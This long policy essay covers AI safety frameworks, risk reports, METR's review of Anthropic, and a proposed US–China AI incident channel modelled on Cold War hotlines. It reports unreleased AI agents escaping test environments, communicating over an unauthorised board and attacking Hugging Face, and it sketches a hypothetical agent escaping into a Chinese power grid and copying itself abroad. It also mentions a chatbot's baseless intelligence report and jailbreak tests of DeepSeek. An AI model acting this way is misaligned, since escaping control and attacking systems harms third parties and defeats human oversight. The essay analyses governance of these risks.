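A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it watches for, explains how it tests for them and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a set level. A system card gives the test results and known faults of a particular model. A risk report covers a period of time instead of a product, and in it the developer argues that the risk from its models, including those only its own staff use, is acceptably low. For example, according to METR's *Review of the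 Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that later led to catastrophe.

| Document | What a customer learns | What a rival government could learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the developer promises to do | Which abilities the developer expects or fears | How close its models are to the thresholds |
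| System card | How well a product works and where it fails | The least that the country's AI can do | Stronger models in the laboratory |
| Risk report | Whether the company manages its risks competently | How much AI speeds up the company's research, and how well staff control their models | Any evidence the company redacts |

A rival can learn most from risk reports, because they go furthest in describing work inside the laboratory.

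### From a test to a safeguard

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or chemical weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company asked volunteers to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use the model scored 63 per cent.

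Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. Its policy therefore required stronger safeguards. The company tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous answers.

A Chinese ministry could learn from this episode that an American product might give amateurs real help with a weapon both countries fear, and that its developer had accepted extra costs while the evidence was still uncertain. Chinese experts could even try to get past the model's classifiers, but they could not find out whether an American agency had a copy without those classifiers.

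A published safeguard may also work less well than its developer believes. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and it revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Until then, outsiders could not have known from the company's documents that the protection was incomplete.

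### From Seoul to legal duties

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. Four more companies joined later. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

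California's SB 53 turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks, which the law defines as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If they change the framework significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

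The law also lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could harm national security. They must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of material they removed and why, so a rival at least learns that something is missing.

In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They have to publish only summaries, and only when needed to deal with the risks, so the AI Office can learn much more than the Chinese government can.

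Legal duties should make these documents somewhat more believable, because a company that publishes false claims about catastrophic risk can now face a penalty. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company spending billions on computers, but damaging evidence could help other people sue it. After the November 2026 elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these matched what they told Congress and regulators. Companies that take this advice may make more accurate promises but fewer of them.

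### The Chinese record

Chinese companies have published much less about how they would handle extreme risks. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models, protect data, be more transparent and support safety research. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to set danger thresholds or to stop work on a model that crossed one. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments, but none of the 12 frameworks METR counted in December 2025 came from a Chinese company.

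The closest Chinese equivalent is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and American models. None crossed a red line, but its researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. A similarly cautious finding had led Anthropic to add safeguards in May 2025, but the laboratory could not oblige any company to act on its results.

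The Chinese government relies more on approval before release. Companies must register public generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, and 346 had been registered by the end of March 2025. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks to check, many of them concerning political content, discrimination or privacy. A government-backed safety framework, revised in September 2025, focuses more on weapons and loss of human control. But companies send their registration files to regulators without publishing them, so an American official can learn that a model passed without learning how it scored on biology.

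Outside assessments put Chinese companies near the bottom, alongside some American ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C for overall safety. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D−. Meta and xAI also received a D. The graders relied heavily on public documents, so a company that did careful work in private would score badly.

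Chinese developers are more open in another respect, since many let anyone download their models' weights. In September 2025 an American government centre tested DeepSeek's models and reported that the most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had an interest in an unflattering comparison, but Chinese scientists could repeat the test on the same weights. Chinese officials can put questions to a closed American model but can't inspect its weights.

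### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's risk report could contain only true statements and still give readers the wrong impression. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

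The difference mattered because Anthropic's framework includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR could make this comparison because it had unusual access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased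 models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. METR's main measure, a score combining many tests, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

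Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Such redactions can feed a secrecy spiral. Under METR's central estimate, Anthropic would make as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. A Chinese planner who assumed the worst would use the upper estimate of three years. The redacted evidence might have narrowed that range, although METR noted that much of it was open to several interpretations. Full publication would therefore have given competitors useful information without necessarily establishing how fast Anthropic was progressing.

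Even a friendly legislature could not obtain the evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify, but refused to share the full report. Byrne wrote back the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. If a committee in an allied country has to bargain for a confidential copy, a Chinese ministry has little prospect of getting one.

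The assessment still made Anthropic's claims more credible than they would have been alone. METR had already shown that it would criticise the company. In May 2026, it judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on expectations about future models, not on observations of current ones. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have helped, but Anthropic did not give METR's work as its reason.

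Companies seem more willing to let evaluators discuss control of AI than the speed of AI progress. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluators study whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. Except where the report says otherwise, METR found no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. This is encouraging for confidence-building because rivals have good reason to want information about loss of control, and sharing it reveals less about who is ahead.

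### Admitting to break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their unreleased models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In OpenAI's case, agents that were supposed to stay inside a test communicated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September Anthropic had reported another incident, the fourth of its kind according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

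These admissions brought legal action and political scrutiny. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and on 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). In Britain, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The business committee wanted to ask four American companies whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

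A company interested only in its image would have preferred silence, so the disclosures are some evidence of honesty. The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face knew it was under attack and OpenAI might have struggled to keep its part secret for long. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the United Nations Security Council that his staff had tried to use American models for defence but were blocked by the models' safeguards, so they turned to an open Chinese model (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

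A government can believe that a rival country's AI lab is honest and still doubt that the lab can control its models. OpenAI's admission of a failure might lead Chinese officials to trust its next safety report more but also to fear its models more. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing probably thinks the greatest risk of uncontrollable AI comes from an American lab rushing out a new model. The July incidents would have strengthened that fear. They could also have made Beijing more willing to talk, which is why the think tank suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack.

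Before those talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that attacked Anthropic by name and asked whether Washington should first investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to disclose risks. The Center for American Progress considered most of this demand already met, citing the state investigations and an Illinois law that requires independent audits of leading AI models. That seems generous, since the audits do not begin until January 2028. Washington responded to the incidents in part by proposing a way for the two governments to notify each other of such events.

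### Where the government stays silent

Company frameworks do not bind the US government, whose agencies may use modified copies of a model under different rules. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that the most consequential government uses of AI are the least visible, because states hide sensitive operations and their suppliers have contractual reasons not to discuss them. Pozniak and Sania screened almost 80,000 records of research papers and identified only 12 that directly concerned the evaluation of AI for foreign policy. Among other remedies, they propose a redacted system card that would describe a government system's relevant properties without exposing secrets.

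The Trump administration has not gone even that far with its own tests. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Officials invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to the White House on 4 August for an overview, but did not plan to publish the text, according to reports quoted in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026). Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

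The government reached an agreement with the group that month but then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* in early November. In a letter dated 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them. Most were messages identifying "trusted partners" with early access to a model, and officials had taken those names from confidential customer lists. Officials said that releasing the records could gravely damage national security. Protecting the customer lists is understandable, but the case for secrecy is weaker for the framework itself, a seven-page document whose outline several companies already know.

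Without the framework's text, a foreign official can't tell whether the reviews are meant to keep dangerous models off the market or to give American agencies an early look at new hacking tools. Allies face uncertainty too, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The Center for American Progress reports that the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. This exemption might reassure Beijing that the framework isn't aimed at Chinese companies, but Beijing can't confirm it from an official text. Washington could publish the procedure and the danger levels that concern it while keeping the partners' names secret.

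Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. A rival who reads that clause learns that one company's carelessness, perhaps a Chinese company's, could lower standards at another. California's rule that companies must explain changes makes such retreats easier to notice but does not prevent them.

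### Shared terms or public relations?

Sceptics can make a good case that these documents are mainly public relations, since a reputation for safety helps companies sell their models. The companies choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what to redact. No company did better than a C+ from the Future of Life Institute. Publishing a framework has not stopped any company from building stronger models.

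The case for publication rests partly on companies disclosing information against their own interest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had doubted the value of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it did not have to share. His approval depends on Anthropic not having left out the most alarming information, which readers of the public version cannot check.

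Publication has also given the two countries some common vocabulary. The European code covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and the Shanghai framework covers most of the same dangers. Chinese state television wanted the September talks to begin by distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. Negotiators could start with the dangers on both lists and try to agree on a warning level for each.

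Agreement on a warning level would not show that either side was telling the truth about its models. METR's work suggests that outside reviewers can help most when they see a company's private evidence and can publish their disagreements with the company. Two rival governments would first have to find reviewers they both trusted. The Center for American Progress would go further and have both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, since Chinese developers could use the research to make their own models safer.

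## Crisis hotlines and the US–China AI incident channel

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid has to decide within hours whether it is under attack. Company risk reports may come out months after the events they describe, which is too late to help. In such emergencies, governments use hotlines to send each other urgent messages and incident channels to report a particular kind of accident. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel for AI.

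Such a line needs:

- a trigger, so that officials know when to send a message;
- a sender who has the facts and the authority to pass them on;
- a connection that keeps working in a crisis and that nobody else can read or imitate;
- someone at the other end who answers and can quickly reach a decision-maker;
- a reason for the receiver to believe the message.

Engineers had largely solved the problem of the connection by the 1970s. Most of the failures since then have come from people and procedures.

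### The Moscow–Washington line

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, he had the news broadcast on Moscow radio to save time.

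The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate accurately and to think before replying. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as a backup. Both sides encrypted their messages on a commercial Norwegian machine, so neither had to reveal its own secret encryption methods. Operators sent test messages every hour, which kept the line staffed at all times.

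The hotline's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, recalled that a duty officer rang him early that morning to say that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was on the line and wanted the president. When McNamara asked why the officer was calling him, he learned that the line, nearly four years after it opened, still ended in the Pentagon and had no extension to the White House. Technicians quickly connected one.

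Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged about 20 messages in six days. The most useful may have been the one Johnson sent on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean might have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. Kosygin had some reason to believe Johnson's explanation, since Soviet ships nearby could watch where the aircraft went.

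Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson sent the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A ceasefire took hold that day, and the superpowers stayed out of the fighting. The hotline let Kosygin deliver the threat faster, but it also made both leaders less likely to misunderstand what the other was threatening to do.

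### Rules about what to report

The 1963 hotline agreement let each leader decide when to write. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that made notification mandatory in some cases. Each country had to tell the other at once about an accidental or unexplained event that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Each also had to announce missile tests that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other. A country that lost control of a weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it.

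The condition about a risk of war was the weak point, because the country that had the accident decided whether it was serious enough to meet that condition. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack after data from a training exercise got into the live system. Officers found the mistake within minutes. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a worried complaint five days later, after newspapers had reported the alarm.

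The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, by contrast, set limits on what captains could do and gave the American and Soviet navies a way to complain about violations. In the late 1960s their warships had regularly cut across each other's paths and aimed guns at each other, and an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in 1967. The agreement banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, set out signals for dangerous manoeuvres, and normally required three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger shipping. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the complaints.

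According to commonly quoted figures, incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year after the agreement. The comparison is rough, because the navies did not publish full lists and captains decided what to report as an incident. Relations between the two countries had also improved by 1972. But the Soviet navy was growing at the time, so opportunities for collisions were probably increasing.

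The agreement left out submerged submarines, whose movements both navies wanted to keep secret. American and Russian submarines collided in the Barents Sea in 1992 and again in 1993. An AI agreement could have the same gap if it covered released models but exempted secret government projects.

### Centres with a daily routine

A hotline between leaders may sit unused for years, but the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open in September 1987, exchange routine notices. The American center is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the defence ministry. Their staff began with notices of missile launches and the data that arms control treaties required, using standard forms that were quick to translate. Because they handled ordinary messages all the time, they knew the equipment and would notice if the other side stopped sending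 messages.

In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists describes the centres as an open, secure line that operates day and night, and considers them a possible model for AI. She thinks a fixed form for AI incidents would have an added benefit, because governments would first have to settle the technical and organisational questions it raised.

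In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to also use the centres for messages about serious cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 American officials used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, and received a noncommittal reply. The channel could do little when the receiver was responsible for the incident and did not intend to admit it.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind their radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase from which he could have authorised a nuclear launch. After several minutes it became clear that the rocket was flying away from Russia. It fell into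 the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

Norway had done everything the rules required and told Russia about the launch weeks earlier. The notice reached the foreign ministry in Moscow, but nobody passed it to the radar crews. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to a mistake, since relations with the West were fairly good and a surprise attack would have made little sense.

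An AI warning could get lost in the same way. A message to a vice-premier's office in Beijing would do little good unless someone there knew which engineers at which power company to call.

### When China did not answer

The United States and China have had direct lines between their leaders since 1998 and between their defence ministries since 2008. These lines have often failed in crises because nobody at the Chinese end would talk. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

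On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing there. American diplomats spent hours trying to find a senior official in Beijing who would take their calls. Two decades later, Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that when Washington had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

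China's refusal in 2023 was more deliberate. On 4 February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line. China declined, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, describes this period as part of a long pattern of military contacts starting and stopping. China had suspended defence contacts in August 2022, and the Pentagon said China had since "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of senior talks. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore the contacts.

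China's silence has two common explanations. Chinese officials rarely speak to foreigners about a crisis before the top leadership has settled its position, which may take a day or more. Beijing has also suspected that hotlines encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer to China's coast by making it safer to operate there. Better equipment would not remove either cause. Beijing might likewise complain that an AI incident channel lets American companies take risks and apologize afterwards.

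### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under President Biden. Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two countries would launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* (2026). Lim and Kok note that the two sides did not formalise the dialogue at the time.

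On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, held eight hours of talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that its next meeting might be in about two months. He added that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of consultations on the economy and trade, and called it candid and constructive.

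The agenda was narrow. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Greer had ruled out discussing American controls on chip exports. The talks went ahead 12 days after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, so both governments were willing to keep the incident channel separate from their main disputes.

Trump himself sounded less interested. In late September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The leaders' summit in Washington, from 23 to 25 September, at first seemed to have produced little on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written on the summit's last day, said the meeting had closed without a formal AI agreement.

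### Two versions of one agreement

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet by November, and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

The next day, China's foreign ministry issued a list of eight results that also included an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the one-page statement as light on detail. Xi's emphasis during the summit had been slightly different. He told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account as summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

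The difference in names could cause disputes over which incidents the channel covers. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese officials went on calling it artificial intelligence. Trump appears to use the new term for AI in general, but a lawyer could argue that an "SI incident" must involve an extremely capable model, and that an ordinary chatbot's dangerous mistake does not count.

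Beijing also gave the channel less attention than Washington did. When a journalist asked on 28 September whether the bilateral talks would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes him on the dialogue and "other channels", with no mention of incident alerts. The question was about global rules, so he had no particular reason to bring them up. However, Huxiu's article from the same day also found that China had not clearly taken responsibility for its end of the channel.

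In the September statements, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which may matter as much for AI. If a military AI system caused an incident, officers might use the military line while civilian officials used the AI channel, and the two groups could give different accounts.

### What happened in November

Bessent described the plan again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports him saying that the two countries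 had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

The speech added little about procedure. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and favoured at least minimum guardrails, but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

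By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting of the AI dialogue or said that the incident channel was working. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might count as the promised November session, but a short exchange between two presidents could not have settled who would staff the channel at night. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

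### What the channel still lacks

The Cold War agreements suggest what a working procedure would have to contain. The last column of the table gives one possible answer to each open question.

| Question | Public position in early December 2026 | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Serious" incidents, or those that threaten national security | Report any AI agent that enters a network in the other country without permission, whether or not it does damage |
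| Staffing | Not stated; the Treasury has led for the United States | Trained duty officers on both sides at all hours, with a list of technical contacts |
| Response time | Not stated | Acknowledge an alert within 30 minutes and send first facts within six hours |
| Duties after an alert | Not stated | The sender helps to stop the system and keeps its records; the receiver shares what it sees in its own network |

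A threshold based on whether an event has occurred is easier to apply than one based on how serious it is. In the first hours, engineers may know that an agent has entered a foreign network without knowing what it has done there. Under a rule about national security, officials would have to decide how much harm the agent might do before sending the message, and the 1979 false alarm suggests they might decide to say nothing. According to Huxiu, the main disagreement is over this same question of seriousness, and China does not want Washington alone to decide what counts as a serious threat.

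If the threshold for alerts is low and companies' AI agents probe foreign computers every day, the duty officers could receive hundreds of alerts and stop reading them carefully. The governments could send minor cases as a weekly list instead. This would also give the staff some routine work, which has benefited the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that contact points, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents would help clarify facts early in a crisis. He thinks the channel could become the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises, and that it requires shared vulnerabilities more than trust. His argument fits the history of the naval agreement, since both navies wanted to avoid collisions even while they prepared to fight each other.

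### An escaped agent

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new model can attack computer systems. At 2 a.m. in California, an agent built on the model escapes its isolated environment and enters the network of a power company in southern China, perhaps because it has mistaken that network for part of the test. The first part of this scenario is plausible because a test of OpenAI's agents spilled over into another organisation's computers in July.

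At 4 a.m. Chinese engineers notice commands from American addresses, but they can't tell whether an intelligence agency, a criminal or software is responsible. The company finds the breach in its records at 6 a.m. It has no general federal duty to inform Washington, and California's deadlines give it at least a day to tell the state. Its lawyers may want to know more before the company admits to breaking into a foreign power grid.

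At 7 a.m. Beijing uses the channel to ask what is happening. The American duty officer checks with the intelligence agencies, which know nothing, and replies that the United States is not responsible. At 10 a.m. the company's call reaches Washington and makes the honest reply look like a lie. A better first answer would have been that the government did not yet know and was contacting the companies. To do that, the officer would need a current list of people to call at each one.

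The power company also needs practical information. The American company could supply the addresses the agent is using, the time it escaped, the passwords it has taken and a way to shut it down. Chinese engineers could report which machines it has reached. Neither side would have to describe how the model works. If the agent has copied itself to rented computers in other countries, those governments will need the information too, but a bilateral channel has no procedure for telling them.

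Delay becomes much more dangerous if the agent reaches military systems. Al-Sayed points out that the same networks may serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on one could look like preparation for an attack on the other. She notes that the 2022 US nuclear policy seems to allow a nuclear response to some extremely damaging non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. An intrusion into a power company is very unlikely to lead to a nuclear response, but officials in either capital who had lost contact with part of their command system would have much less time to wait for an explanation.

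### A false report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported a different case on 18 September, two days before the September talks. Citing four sources, it said a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship. In Huxiu's retelling, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to examine information about a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran.

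Commanders acted on it. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to intercept and board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report. He concluded that the intelligence was baseless, and the commanders called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

Huxiu notes that the CNN report was followed by the New York talks and then the published agreement. It suggests that these events are connected, but concedes that neither government has said so. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because Trump and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue in May, months before CNN's story, and the July break-ins gave Washington another reason to propose alerts. Officials in both capitals may have known about the ship much earlier, but nobody has shown that it influenced them.

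An alert system would not have prevented this mistake, because people can only warn of an AI incident they have noticed, and the American officers thought they had good intelligence. The safeguard that worked was the senior analyst's second reading, which depended on the analyst having enough time and confidence to question the report.

A channel for questions might have helped a little. Washington could have asked Beijing about the ship's cargo before boarding it, much as European governments could ask a neighbour about unusual military activity. Commanders would have resisted, because a crew that really was carrying weapons parts could have changed course or thrown them overboard. The channel would probably have been more useful after a boarding. If the boarding had gone ahead and someone had died, an early admission that the intelligence came from a faulty AI report might have kept the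 incident from growing. That admission would also have been deeply embarrassing, which is a reason to agree on the duty to explain before an incident happens.

### Governments may not know what companies know

Al-Sayed objects to copying the nuclear centres mainly because they handle information that governments produce themselves, such as when a defence ministry will launch a missile. Private companies, by contrast, build the most advanced American AI under light federal regulation, and some of this year's break-ins became public only because the companies reported them. She concludes that such a channel is pointless without regulation of AI companies and ways to hold them responsible. She also fears that an arrangement between states would draw attention away from the companies whose safety failures caused an incident.

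Calling the channel "pointless" seems too strong, because even without new laws, a company that has broken into a Chinese network has good reason to want its government's help, and officials could use the channel to tell China. The two governments could also use it to ask about or deny attacks that involve no company. But Al-Sayed is right that reporting rules should come first. A federal rule requiring companies to report an escaped agent within a few hours would probably improve the channel more than any agreement on equipment. China would need an equivalent rule for its own developers. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, also sees the absence of private companies as a gap in the plan.

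### A warning can look like cover

A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a runaway AI agent and use the incident channel to make the excuse sound official. The other government would know this, so it might distrust a true warning.

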